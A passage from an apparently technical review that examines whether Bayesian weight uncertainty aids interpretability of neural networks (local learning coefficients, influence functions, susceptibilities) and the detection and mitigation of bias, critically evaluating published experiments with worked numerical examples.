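An ordinary network with two hidden units might have a weight of 3 from some input to unit 1 and a weight of −1 from the same input to unit 2. Swapping the two units leaves the function unchanged, and the usual prior gives both versions the same probability. So even if the data determine the function perfectly, the posterior for unit 1's weight is split equally between 3 and −1, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. No network in the posterior has a weight of 1 for that unit, and the apparent uncertainty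 is unrelated to lesions.

With 50 hidden units, the exact posterior for this input's weight is the same for all 50, so it can't tell them apart.

The size of a weight can be arbitrary too, as in the tiny network with output a × b × x. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, note the same problem in typical deep networks, where smaller weights out of a hidden unit can offset larger weights into it.

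An approximation built around one trained network doesn't show how much a weight can differ between training runs. It might give unit 1's weight as 3 ± 0.1, which looks informative, but another run could give −1 ± 0.1 for the same weight.

Defenders can reply that interpretation does not require individual weights. Swapping hidden units changes neither the predictions nor the heatmaps, and the centred curves of an additive model have a fixed meaning as long as the inputs vary independently enough. Relevance determination also still works, because renumbering the hidden units does not change whether all the weights leaving an input are zero.

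This is a good reply, but it gives up much of the original claim. Only properties of the whole function and structures that the engineer designed to be readable remain interpretable, and most of the weights in a language model are neither.

### A posterior around one trained network

A newer line of research studies a single trained network, in which the numbering of the parts is arbitrary but fixed. Much of it comes from Timaeus, a research organisation, and builds on singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of models in which many weight settings give the same function. The main tool is a local posterior:

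p(w) ∝ exp( −nβ L(w) − (γ/2) |w − w*|² )

Here w* is the trained setting of the weights and L is the average training loss. The first term gives low probability to weights that fit the data badly, and the second, a Gaussian prior, pulls the weights towards w*. nβ sets the strength of the first term, and γ sets the strength of the second.

Researchers sample from this distribution with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, adding the pull toward w* to every step. They usually start several chains at w* and record the losses as the chains run. In a direction where the loss is (c/2)(w − w*)², the samples have variance 1/(nβc + γ), so they spread out more where changing the weights raises the loss less. With nβ = 30 and γ = 300, the standard deviation is 0.058 if the loss is flat and 0.017 if c = 100.

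#### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how tightly the data constrain the weights near w*, the trained network's weights. As ε shrinks, the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the loss at w* shrinks roughly as ε^λ.

If the loss rises as u² + v² for two weights u and v, these settings form a disc with area πε, so λ = 1. In the tiny network with output a × b × x, the loss depends only on the product of a and b. The good settings form a thin strip along a curve, its width shrinks as √ε, and λ = ½. More generally, d weights that the data fully determine give λ = d/2, and redundancy lowers it. The estimate comes from the draws:

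λ ≈ nβ × (average loss over the draws − L(w*))

The coefficient λ also affects the ordinary posterior. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) explains that when two solutions fit the data equally well, the posterior favours the one with the lower λ. The log odds are roughly the difference in λ times log n. With 10,000 examples, a difference of 1 favours the simpler solution by about 10,000 to 1, ignoring constant factors.

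#### Bayesian influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model would change if one training example counted for slightly more. The classical version needs the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which is enormous and usually has no inverse in a large network. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace it with a covariance over draws from the local posterior:

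influence of example i on φ = −Cov( ℓᵢ(w), φ(w) )

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on training example i, and φ can be any quantity of interest, such as the loss on a test example. Suppose three equally likely weight settings give losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 on the training example and 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 on the test example. The covariance is 0.027, so the influence is −0.027, and giving the training example slightly more weight should lower the expected test loss. A hospital could use this to look for the training scans that led network C to call a lesion malignant.

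Adam and colleagues compute the same covariance between any two inputs, whether or not the network trained on them. When two inputs have a high covariance, the same changes to the weights make the network perform worse on both, which suggests that they depend on the same parts of the network. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses Bayesian influence functions to detect anomalous inputs.

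#### Susceptibilities

A susceptibility measures how one component responds to a change in the data. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, replace a small fraction h of the training distribution with other data, such as legal text, and define

χ = (1/nβ) × (rate of change of the average of φ with h, at h = 0) = −Cov( φ, L_new − L )

L_new is the loss on the other data. For a component such as an attention head, a part of a language model that moves information between positions in a text, φ is the rise in overall loss when only that head's weights vary. The covariance form needs draws only from the original local posterior, so it does not require retraining the model on legal text.

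The new data can be a single token in its context. Once each head's average is subtracted, a negative value means that changes to the head that raise the overall loss also tend to make this token less probable, so the head seems to support the prediction. A positive value suggests that the head suppresses it.

### What the probes recovered

Adam and colleagues proved that the loss covariance between two tasks is zero if the tasks use entirely separate weights. To test the measure, they trained a two-layer transformer, the architecture behind most language models, to add and divide numbers modulo 97. The measure distinguished the two tasks: covariances between addition and division problems clustered around zero, while those within each task were much larger. The test was fairly easy, because each task had its own input vocabulary and so used some separate weights by design.

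#### The induction circuit

Baker and colleagues studied a language model with 3 million weights and 16 attention heads in two layers. Earlier work, partly by the same researchers, had identified five of the heads as an induction circuit. After a pair of tokens such as "the cat" has appeared in a text, this circuit raises the probability of "cat" when "the" appears again.

The researchers measured every head's susceptibility to 20,000 tokens from each of their data sets, then used principal component analysis to find the main patterns. The second pattern in each layer separated the heads in the circuit from all the others and linked them to repeated sequences in the text. The same separation appeared in four models trained from different random starts. A third pattern partly matched the heads that predict closing brackets.

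This is a success for a method that starts without labels for the heads, but the second pattern explained only 1.8% of the variance in the first layer and 0.4% in the second. Over 95% of the variance came from a pattern that was nearly the same for every head, which Baker and colleagues interpret as what the model has learned about where words begin and end.

Part of that dominant pattern may come from the estimator, which multiplies two averages, one over draws in which only a single head varies and one over draws in which the whole network varies. The second average depends on the token but not on the head, so it introduces the same pattern into every head's results.

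#### Clusters of tokens

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights. They described each of 780,000 tokens in context by its susceptibilities for 32 components and grouped tokens with similar values into 510 clusters.

Many clusters reflect how a token is used as well as which token it is. An asterisk that means multiplication falls in a different cluster from one that marks italics. The words "will", "must", "should" and "would" share a cluster when they follow a subject. A language model wrote the cluster labels and the researchers reviewed them. They judged that a single theme described more than 90% of the examples in most of a random sample of 30 clusters.

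They also compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, which are trained to break a model's internal activity into a large set of simpler parts. For 259 of the 510 clusters, they found a matching feature, defined as one that was unusually active on at least 80% of the sampled examples. The agreement is more impressive because the features came from a different model, Pythia-70M. However, the average cluster had only about as much variety as two or three equally common tokens. A feature that only detects commas would match a cluster of commas, so the comparison doesn't show that both methods found the same computation.

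#### The plain Gaussian control

Any random change to the weights will affect some tokens more than others, so Gordon and colleagues checked whether the shape of the local posterior matters by setting nβ to zero. This removes the loss from the formula and leaves only a Gaussian around the trained weights.

| | Local posterior | Plain Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters found | 510 | 288 |
| Average cluster size | 976 | 567 |
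| Average token entropy within a cluster | 1.23 | 0.94 |
| Variance explained by the first pattern | 71% | 87% |
| Separate clusters for opening and closing quotation marks | Yes | No |

The loss term clearly helps, but the plain Gaussian found more than half as many clusters without it, so much of the structure may be detectable by perturbing the weights and checking which losses change together. Removing the loss term also lets the draws move further in directions where the loss is steep. A Gaussian matched to the curvature of the loss, as in the Laplace approximation, would be a better control because it would show whether sampling reveals anything that curvature alone does not.

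#### Changing the training data

Retraining is a stronger check because it tests whether the measurements predict the effects of an intervention. Wang and Murfet used the susceptibilities of the 3-million-weight model to choose the tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit. They then trained new models in which these tokens counted zero, one, two or four times as much as usual, with four models for each setting.

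With a weight of zero, the induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With a weight of four, they formed sooner, and the models often had three instead of the usual one or two. The method identified data that matter to the circuit, but repeated sequences are easy to find directly, and ignoring them in training would probably have a similar effect.

Their second experiment is harder to explain away. They trained small transformers to classify strings of brackets as correctly nested or not. The training data left out strings like "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are incorrectly nested. A model could therefore fit the training data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by just counting the brackets. The left-out strings show which rule a model has learned, since a model that counts gets them all wrong.

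Wang and Murfet estimated how each training string affects each solution's learning coefficient. They then created two new training sets by adding strings that should make one solution more complex, and trained 100 models on each version.

| Training data | Intended effect | Average accuracy on left-out strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| Extra "almost nested" strings | Make nesting more complex | 0.004 |
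| Extra "almost equal" strings | Make counting more complex | 0.497 |

Both changes moved the models in the intended direction, even though the two rules give the same answer on every added string. However, the "almost equal" strings lowered the learning coefficient of both solutions, especially nesting, rather than making counting more complex. The relative change still favoured nesting, so the result supports the learning coefficient as a guide to which solution training will find. It supports susceptibilities less, because they had predicted a different change. Wang and Murfet suggest that the added data were too large a change for an estimate based on infinitesimal changes.

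### Objections

#### The draws may travel too far

The results depend on nβ, γ and the sampler's step size, and Baker and colleagues concede that the effects of these settings are poorly understood. At γ = 300, a weight that the loss does not constrain has a standard deviation of 0.058. This is a sizable perturbation, nearly three times the standard deviation of about 0.02 that engineers often use to initialize transformer weights.

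Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found that this is a serious problem in Pythia-1B, which has about a billion weights. Under standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the draws no longer described the trained network. With a pull strong enough to prevent this, the draws reflected only the prior, the same kind of plain Gaussian used as the control for Pythia-14M.

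Ji and colleagues therefore used only draws that preserved the predictions. Within that region, the learning coefficient was almost entirely a matter of curvature:

λ ≈ ½ Σᵢ nβμᵢ / (nβμᵢ + γ)

The μᵢ are the curvatures of the loss in different directions. At one representative setting, effects other than curvature changed the estimate by 0.03%. Without the factor of ½, the sum is MacKay's 1992 count of well-determined parameters, so at this scale the newer theory added very little to the older one.

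In the formula, each direction's contribution to λ also depends on the settings. With nβ = 30 and γ = 300, a direction with curvature 100 adds 0.45 and one with curvature 1 adds 0.045, although each would add 0.5 in the theoretical limit. Ji and colleagues found no gap between large and small curvatures that would suggest a natural cut-off. Miani's kernel posterior has the same difficulty.

#### Agreement with known mechanisms is partial

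To test the learning coefficient against a known mechanism, Ji and colleagues first removed or altered components of Pythia-1B and measured the effect on its predictions. This identified 26 heads and other components that the model uses to match brackets. Ranking all 144 of the model's components by learning coefficient gave a similar order to ranking them by importance, with a correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16.

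They also followed the model through 154 stages of training. When a component's total curvature changed, its importance tended to change too, with a typical correlation of 0.51. But the correlation was almost the same, 0.50, when they used the typical importance across the model instead of the component's own. Total curvature is therefore much better at showing when the model as a whole is changing than at showing which component is responsible. A different measure, the curvature with respect to the strength of a component's output, was specific to the component and had a correlation of 0.97.

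#### A sensitivity is not an intervention

Influence functions and susceptibilities describe how a local posterior would respond to a tiny change in the data. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) points out that this response differs from what a network does when training continues. The bracket experiment shows that the two can agree, but larger models give reason for caution.

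Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used classical influence functions to choose fine-tuning examples that should make four language models, with 1 to 7 billion weights each, more or less willing to decline unanswerable questions. Doubling the weight of these examples or deleting them had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers in the same examples worked much better, so the influence scores were useful for choosing examples even though they didn't predict the effect of reweighting them. Bayesian influence functions might do better, but they also estimate the effects of very small reweightings.

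#### Larger models are harder to read

Gordon and colleagues found fewer clusters when they repeated their analysis on larger models, with 510 in Pythia-14M and 249 in a model with 1.4 billion weights. A larger model presumably responds to more patterns, so the decline probably reflects a limit of the method. They suggest that sampling becomes harder and distances become noisier as the number of components grows. The clusters from the small model were still recognisable in the larger ones.

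Cost is a smaller obstacle. Baker and colleagues estimate that measuring every attention head in a 1.4-billion-weight model at one point in training costs about $5,000.

#### None of this requires calibration

The local posterior is a poor guide to whether a model's confidence is justified. If a language model is right 80% of the time when it states 99% confidence, its losses on different bracket problems can still rise and fall together across the draws, so the covariances could still reveal a bracket circuit. None of these experiments averages predictions over the draws or compares stated confidence with accuracy.

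The draws also come from a very different distribution from the one Bayesian averaging requires. Setting nβ = 30 multiplies the average loss per token by 30, whereas an ordinary posterior would multiply it by the number of training tokens, which is about a billion for a million texts of 1,024 tokens. Finding circuits this way is therefore not evidence that averaging over a model's weights gives calibrated predictions.

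## Whether weight uncertainty can reveal and reduce bias

Advocates also hope that uncertainty over the weights will help engineers find and reduce bias. The word has at least three meanings in this literature:

- Systematic error, the statistician's meaning: an estimate that is too high or too low on average, however often one repeats the study.
- Reliance on a shortcut: use of a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about, such as a scanner mark.
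- Unequal errors: a higher error rate for one group of people than for another.

Shortcuts often cause a network to make more errors on some groups than on others. Suppose most training scans come from a hospital that marks malignant lesions. A network can rely on the mark and still have a low average loss, but it will miss malignant lesions in patients from other hospitals. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) adds that in many real data sets nobody has labelled the groups, so engineers cannot give the neglected group more weight. Bayesian methods can also increase systematic error, which is a separate problem.

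### How a prior adds systematic error

Suppose a hospital estimates how far a group's average result on some test lies from the general average. The prior for this difference is Gaussian, with mean 0 and the same variance as the noise in a single measurement. With n measurements from the group,

estimate = n / (n + 1) × average of the measurements

The prior therefore pulls estimates for the smallest groups most strongly towards those for everyone else. It shrinks an average of four measurements by 20% and a single measurement by 50%. If the true difference is 2, the estimate will average 1.6 for a group with four measurements and 1 for a group with one.

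The pull also reduces random error, which is why statisticians use it. It makes estimates more accurate on average for groups near the prior's centre, but can make them less accurate for groups far from it. If both variances are 1, a single raw measurement has an average squared error of 1. The Bayesian estimate's average squared error is 0.25 from noise plus a quarter of the squared true difference, which comes to 0.5 for a group whose true difference is 1 and 1.25 for a group whose true difference is 2.

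A Gaussian prior on a network's weights should have a similar effect, because a pattern specific to a small group depends on weights that only a few examples support. Weight decay has the same effect in ordinary training, so the problem is not unique to Bayesian networks, but averaging over the posterior does not remove it.

### Why the posterior should disagree about unusual examples

The argument for detecting bias starts from what the data leave undetermined. Take a simple model that scores lesions by two features:

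score = w₁ × border + w₂ × mark

Each feature is +1 if it suggests malignancy and −1 if it suggests a benign lesion, and the correct score is +1 or −1. The two features agree in 95 of the 100 training scans and conflict in the other five. A scan where they agree gives information only about w₁ + w₂, and a scan where they conflict gives information only about w₁ − w₂.

If the noise and the prior on each weight both have a variance of 1, the posterior standard deviation of the score is 0.10 for a scan on which the features agree and 0.43 for one on which they conflict. The sampled models' scores vary about four times as much on the scans that break the shortcut, even though no one labelled the mark as a shortcut. An engineer could show these scans to a radiologist or make them count for more in training.

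The same reasoning applies to a rare group of patients, but also to blurred scans and odd camera angles. High uncertainty is therefore a sign that an example is unusual, not specifically a sign of bias.

### Training harder on uncertain examples

Stone, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Uncertainty-Weighted Loss for Visual Bias Mitigation*, turned this idea into a training method. They sampled weights with a cyclical form of stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. In each cycle the steps start large, so that the chain can reach a new region, and then shrink before the method collects its samples. For each training image, σ is the standard deviation, across the samples, of the probability given to the correct class. From the second cycle on, the image's loss L becomes

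L × (1 + σ)^κ

The engineer chooses κ using held-out data. With κ = 5, an image with σ = 0.3 counts 3.7 times as much as usual, and one with σ = 0.01 counts 1.05 times as much.

The main test used CIFAR-10S, a version of CIFAR-10 in which 95% of the training images are grey in five classes and 5% are grey in the other five. A network can therefore use the absence of colour as a shortcut to the class. The test set contains every image in both colour and grey. The bias score for each class is the share of the more common version, colour or grey, among the images the network assigns to that class, minus one half. An average score of 0.074 across classes means a split of about 57 to 43.

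| Method | Bias score | Accuracy | Gap in recognition between colour and grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.074 | 88.5% | 13.1 points |
| Bayesian sampling alone | 0.060 | 88.1% | – |
| Bayesian sampling with reweighting | 0.035 | 89.2% | 12.1 points |
| Domain-independent training, told which images are grey | 0.004 | 92.9% | 1.1 points |

Reweighting halved the bias score and beat four of the six methods that used knowledge of the colour shortcut. But the gap between how often the network recognises each class in colour and in grey, shown in the last column, hardly changed. The two measures can differ because the bias score also counts wrong predictions. A network can label equal numbers of colour and grey images "ship" while still recognising real ships far better in one version. The recognition gap probably matters more to anyone harmed by the errors.

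The model tended to be more uncertain about images that broke the colour rule. These made up 5% of the training set, but 20% of the most uncertain tenth and under 2% of the least uncertain tenth. The most uncertain tenth therefore contained about 40% of all the rule-breaking images. But four-fifths of the images in that tenth followed the rule, so the method also gave much of its extra weight to images that were difficult for other reasons.

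The experiment also lacked a control that reweighted images by the network's mistakes. Those mistakes point to images that break a shortcut too, and using them requires no posterior. Without this comparison, we cannot tell how much the Bayesian uncertainty contributed.

Stone and colleagues built a second data set, CIFAR-10M, in which 5% of the images in every class are grey, so grey images are a minority but colour gives no clue to the class. They report that reweighting reduced the gap in recognition between colour and grey images from 1.8 percentage points to 0.6. The first figure does not match the recognition rates printed beside it. With ordinary training, the model recognised 92.1% of colour images and 91.6% of grey ones, a gap of 0.5. With reweighting, it recognised 93.6% and 93.0%, a gap of 0.6. The published gaps could be averages of the differences within each class, but the paper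 does not describe them that way. By the printed rates, reweighting improved recognition of both kinds of image but did not narrow the gap.

In a more realistic test, the researchers trained a face detector on photographs of celebrities and tested it on a collection balanced by race and age. The faces with the lowest uncertainty in training were mostly well lit, facing forward and lighter-skinned. Reweighting reduced the gap in detection for every subgroup. This is encouraging, but the Bayesian network trained for 120 passes through the data and the ordinary one for only 30. The comparison also did not include a Bayesian network without reweighting.

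*Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses a later form of the idea that combines mistakes with uncertainty. A single network outputs the parameters α₁, …, α_K of a distribution over the K class probabilities, and its model uncertainty is

u = K / (α₁ + … + α_K)

For two classes, parameters of 1 and 1 give u = 1, and parameters of 9 and 1 give u = 0.2. The method then retrains the network on a separate set of examples, giving misclassified ones extra weight in proportion to u. It doesn't need group labels. Because it also doesn't need a distribution over the network's weights, its results provide little evidence about how useful such a distribution is.

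*NeuronTune* (2025) criticises reweighting in general because it gives only indirect control. Extra weight on unmarked scans encourages a network to stop using the mark but does not identify or change the parts of the network that detect it. The network could also memorise the few unmarked scans. Stone and colleagues suspected this kind of overfitting when their face detector got worse at high values of κ.

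### Sharpening the posterior

To avoid this overfitting, Stone, Ravikumar and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Visual Bias Mitigation by Posterior Estimate Sharpening*, adjusted the sampled networks after training. They first studied artificial pictures of letters, some with a coloured square that usually appeared with one letter. Predictions were more uncertain for pictures that broke this pattern. But the units that responded to the square were not noticeably more uncertain than other units, so the researchers concluded that the disagreement between sampled networks arises in the final layers, where each network combines the features it has found.

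Their method, posterior sharpening, therefore retrains only the final layers. One loss pulls each sampled network's prediction towards the correct answer, and another pulls it towards the average prediction of all the sampled networks. Both losses count uncertain images more heavily. When the gradients of the two losses conflict, the method picks one gradient at random and removes the part of it that opposes the other.

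The pull towards the average is surprising because the average may be wrong. *Visual bias mitigation driven by Bayesian uncertainties* (Stone, 2024), a thesis that develops both methods, provides some evidence that this pull reduces overfitting to the minority examples.

The table gives accuracy on three data sets whose test images do not follow the patterns of the training set. Biased MNIST hides digits among misleading colours, textures and letters. COCO-on-Places pastes objects onto backgrounds, and BAR contains real photographs of actions such as climbing in unfamiliar settings. None of the methods used prior information about the shortcuts. The uncorrected Bayesian result for Biased MNIST comes from the thesis.

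| Method | Biased MNIST | COCO-on-Places | BAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.8% | 35.6% | 51.3% |
| Bayesian network, uncorrected | 32.0% | 33.0% | 52.7% |
| Bayesian network, uncertainty-weighted training | 34.4% | 34.4% | 52.1% |
| Bayesian network, sharpened | 38.6% | 34.9% | 53.9% |
| OccamNet, a non-Bayesian design that favours simple explanations | 65.0% | 43.4% | 52.6% |

Sharpening improved the Bayesian network on all three data sets. On COCO-on-Places, the network gained 1.9 points but still trailed ordinary training, because it had started 2.6 points behind. On BAR, the sharpened network classified about 17 more of the 654 test images correctly than ordinary training did, and the result for ordinary training had an error margin of 1.9 points. OccamNet's large lead on the other two data sets suggests that a network's design can matter much more than its uncertainty.

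The thesis concludes that "Simply using a Bayesian model does not mitigate biases", which fits these results. Stone also tried both methods on outlining polyps in bowel examinations, training on images from five hospitals and testing on images from a sixth. The Dice coefficient measures the overlap between predicted and true outlines on a scale from 0 to 1. On video frames from the sixth hospital, it rose from 0.676 for an ordinary network to 0.682 for a Bayesian one, 0.697 with reweighting, and 0.725 with reweighting and sharpening. Scores varied widely between images, so the smaller gains are uncertain.

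In a further experiment, Stone moved between 15 and 116 unfamiliar frames into the training set. The reweighted network improved steadily as more frames were added, while the ordinary network's results were inconsistent. This supports reweighting when a few unusual examples are available, though both methods need such examples.

### Comparing uncertainty between groups

Uncertainty can also be used to measure fairness. In *Uncertainty as a Fairness Measure*, Kuzucu, Cheong and colleagues (2023) call a model fair if its average uncertainty is the same for every group. They divide one group's average by the other's, separately for model uncertainty and data uncertainty, and accept ratios between 0.8 and 1.2.

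In experiments on artificial data, this measure and ordinary fairness measures disagreed in both directions. One Bayesian network was 95% accurate for each of two groups, but its data uncertainty was 4.7 times as high for one group as for the other. Another had almost equal uncertainty for both groups, with ratios of 1.04 and 1.05, but was 74% accurate for one and 93% accurate for the other.

Kuzucu and colleagues' most prominent real example is COMPAS, a collection of criminal records used to predict reoffending. The network wrongly predicted reoffending for 34% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 10% of the White ones. Model uncertainty was 1.55 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants, and data uncertainty was 1.46 times as high, even though the data contained more Black defendants. Kuzucu and colleagues argue that auditors can get clues about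 the source of a bias from such ratios that they cannot get from error rates. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the common interpretation that higher model uncertainty for a group suggests the data contain too few examples of it.

The COMPAS ratios could have a simpler explanation than a shortage of data. A small change in a network's score changes the predicted probability most when that probability is near 0.5. If the score has a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance of the probability is about 0.00063 at 0.5 and 0.00026 at 0.8. A group whose predictions lie nearer 0.5 will therefore have higher model uncertainty, even if the data determine the weights equally well for both groups. Its data uncertainty will also be higher.

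Ratios also become unstable when uncertainty is close to zero. On a census data set used to predict income, the model uncertainty for women was 521 times that for men, but both values were at most about 0.0001. The study's text describes this result as a bias against men, the opposite of what its table shows.

For language models, *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?* (2025) proposes a measure that combines correctness with certainty. A model might resolve a pronoun correctly in sentences about a male nurse and a female nurse, but be much less certain about one of them. Accuracy alone would not reveal this difference. In its main form, the measure uses the entropy of a single model's answer, so detecting such differences does not require a posterior over the weights.

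### Uncertainty about the unfairness itself

*The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* (Panero, Wit and Scutari, 2026) argues that the uncertainty of the fairness measure is the important quantity for judging how likely a model is to be unfair. An auditor cannot judge this from a high average uncertainty for a group.

Suppose a model's error rate is 10% for a very large group, and it makes 6 errors on 40 people from a small one, a rate of 15%. With a uniform prior, there is a 95% posterior probability that the small group's true error rate is between about 7% and 29%, and an 89% chance that it exceeds 10%. An auditor can weigh that chance against the harm, whereas an auditor who saw only the 15% might raise a false alarm or overlook the problem.

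*B-Fair* (2026), a method for data that vary by location, estimates the uncertainty in a whole fairness assessment. It repeatedly samples from posteriors for the population's make-up and the relevant features, and computes the fairness violation for each sample. The results give an interval for the violation and the probability that it exceeds a chosen limit.

This is probably the most secure use of Bayesian methods in work on bias, but it does not require a Bayesian neural network. The 6-in-40 calculation needs only a count of errors. Panero and colleagues say they use regression models because the posteriors can be checked, in contrast to those of Bayesian neural networks. They also offer a non-Bayesian alternative, the bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on many random resamples of the data.

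With a posterior over weights, an engineer could compute the gap between groups for every sampled network, which would add uncertainty from training to the estimate of that gap. Panero and colleagues point out that fairness corrections that treat the model as a black box omit this uncertainty. The samples would still have to cover the range of plausible networks, and common approximations to the posterior often do not.

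### Cases in which the posterior can be confident and wrong

#### Labels biased against a group

*Principled Uncertainty in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a commercial algorithm that used healthcare costs as a stand-in for health needs and rated Black patients as lower risk than equally ill White patients. Cost was the label, so a model could predict cost accurately and still be wrong about illness.

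Suppose half the patients in a group need extra care, but the records miss 30% of those who do. The recorded rate is then 35%. With 10,000 records, the posterior for the rate has a standard deviation of about half a percentage point, which practically rules out the true value of 50%. More records of the same kind would narrow the posterior further around 35%.

Random labelling mistakes raise data uncertainty, but consistently wrong labels can be as easy to predict as correct ones, so they may not raise either kind of uncertainty. Kuzucu and colleagues hypothesise that their measures could capture biased labels in COMPAS, but they did not test this against unbiased labels.

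A Bayesian model can do better if its likelihood allows for missed cases:

recorded rate = true rate × (1 − share missed)

A recorded rate of 35% is consistent with a true rate of 50% if 30% of cases were missed, or 35% if none were. If the engineer considers any missed share from 0 to 30% possible, the true rate could lie anywhere from 35% to 50%, however many records there are. Ordinary training would not show this uncertainty. But someone has to suspect the labels first, and only outside evidence, such as direct measurements of illness, can narrow the range.

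#### A shortcut without exceptions

In the two-feature model, suppose the border and the mark agree in every training scan. The data then determine w₁ + w₂ but give no information about w₁ − w₂, which keeps its prior spread. For the first scan in use where the two features disagree, the average score is therefore 0 with a standard deviation of 1.41, so the model is appropriately unsure. The mechanism is helpful here, but Izmailov and colleagues found it behind the poor results of Bayesian networks on corrupted images.

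This protection depends on the prior. A mark in the corner may be much easier for a network to use than the shape of a border. We can represent this by giving the border's weight a prior variance of 0.01 and leaving the mark's at 1. If the training data fix w₁ + w₂ at 1, the model confidently gives a malignant lesion with a ragged border but no mark a score of −0.98, with a standard deviation of only 0.20, when the correct score is +1.

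The approximation can also remove the protection. If every sampled network is close to one that relies on the mark, they may all rely on it. Similarly, at least 95% of the sampled networks relied on the watermark in the horse photographs.

Reweighting fails here even with an exact posterior. The training set contains no conflicting scans, so there is nothing to give more weight to.

#### An over-sampled disadvantaged group

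Stone and colleagues warn that the link between bias and uncertainty may disappear if the training data contain too many examples from a disadvantaged group. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 measurements from a poor district, taken with an old machine, and 50 from a rich district, taken with a new one. The noise variance is 4 for the old machine and 1 for the new one. If the prior is wide, the posterior standard deviation of the average is 0.06 for the poor district and 0.14 for the rich one. A method guided by model uncertainty would therefore focus on the rich district, even though individual measurements from the poor one are much less reliable.

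Kuzucu and colleagues found something similar in real data when they tested an ensemble of five networks for detecting signs of depression in video recordings. The data contained about twice as many women as men, but the women's recordings were longer, so cutting all recordings to the same length removed more of what the women had said. Using both sound and images, the ensemble was 59% accurate for women and 73% for men. The ratio between the groups was 1.00 for both model uncertainty and data uncertainty.

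### Priors that favour accuracy on rare groups

If the training data lack the necessary information, an engineer can try to supply it through the prior. Rudner, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the GAP*, designed a group-aware prior that gives higher probability to weights that work well for rare groups. Apart from a constant, its logarithm is

log p(w) − λ × (average loss on examples with group labels)

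Here p(w) is an ordinary Gaussian prior, and λ sets the strength of the added term. Examples from rare groups count for more in the average. Before computing each loss, the method moves the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the loss fastest. This favours weights that stay accurate after small changes, which should help the model predict accurately for new members of a group with few examples.

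The researchers tested the prior on three data sets with known shortcuts. In Waterbirds, the background suggests the kind of bird. In CelebA, 94% of the people labelled blond are women, so gender suggests hair colour. In MultiNLI, words such as "never" suggest that two sentences contradict each other. The table gives each method's accuracy on the group where it did worst.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
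|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% |
| Group-aware prior | 93.8% | 90.2% | 77.8% |

The improvement over ordinary training is very large, though average accuracy on CelebA fell from 95.3% to 91.5%. Most of the improvement probably comes from the group labels. Deep feature reweighting retrains the last layer on a balanced selection of the same labelled examples, without this prior, and achieves about 95% of the gain on Waterbirds and CelebA and about three-quarters on MultiNLI. The results of Just Train Twice show how much an engineer can achieve without a posterior by giving extra weight to examples that a first network gets wrong, using group labels only to choose the method's settings.

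The group-aware method is also only partly Bayesian. Rudner and colleagues search for the single most probable setting of the weights, so the prior acts as an extra penalty in ordinary training. They suggest that averaging over the full posterior could improve the results, but do not test this.

Such a prior can help with a shortcut that has no exceptions in the training data, if the group-labelled examples include some exceptions. The labelled sets were fairly large, with 1,199 images for Waterbirds, 19,867 for CelebA and 82,462 sentence pairs for MultiNLI. Someone also has to know which groups to label, whereas uncertainty-weighted training is meant to work without that knowledge.

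The prior does not correct biased labels, because it measures accuracy against those same labels. In the hospital whose records miss 30% of the patients who need care, a network could predict the records equally well for every group and still lead the hospital to deny care to the patients the records missed. To correct this, the examples that define the prior would need labels based on whether patients are actually ill.

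## Who gains and who loses when a system acts on uncertainty

Reweighting and group-aware priors change how a network learns, but most systems that use uncertainty take a simpler approach. They average several networks, or they abstain and pass doubtful cases to a person. Both methods usually raise overall accuracy, but they can mainly benefit people the model already served well, and abstention can make the remaining answers less accurate for others.

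### How abstention can lower a group's accuracy

Suppose a network classifies lesions for 100 people in each of two groups, and the hospital uses only its confident answers.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 78 | 30 |
| Unsure and right | 12 | 30 |
| Unsure and wrong | 8 | 10 |
| Confident and wrong | 2 | 30 |
| Accuracy on all cases | 90% | 60% |
| Accuracy on confident answers | 97.5% | 50% |

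Accuracy for the two groups combined rises from 75% to 77%, so a hospital that checks only the average would conclude that abstention works. In group B, however, the system withholds 40 answers, 30 of which were right.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, explain this with margins. A prediction's margin is its confidence if it is right, and minus its confidence if it is wrong. For a two-choice question, they define confidence as

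c = ½ log( p / (1 − p) )

Here p is the probability of the chosen answer, so 50% gives a confidence of 0 and 90% gives about 1.1. With a threshold τ, the model abstains on every case whose margin lies between −τ and τ. Its accuracy on the rest is

P(margin ≥ τ) / [ P(margin ≥ τ) + P(margin ≤ −τ) ]

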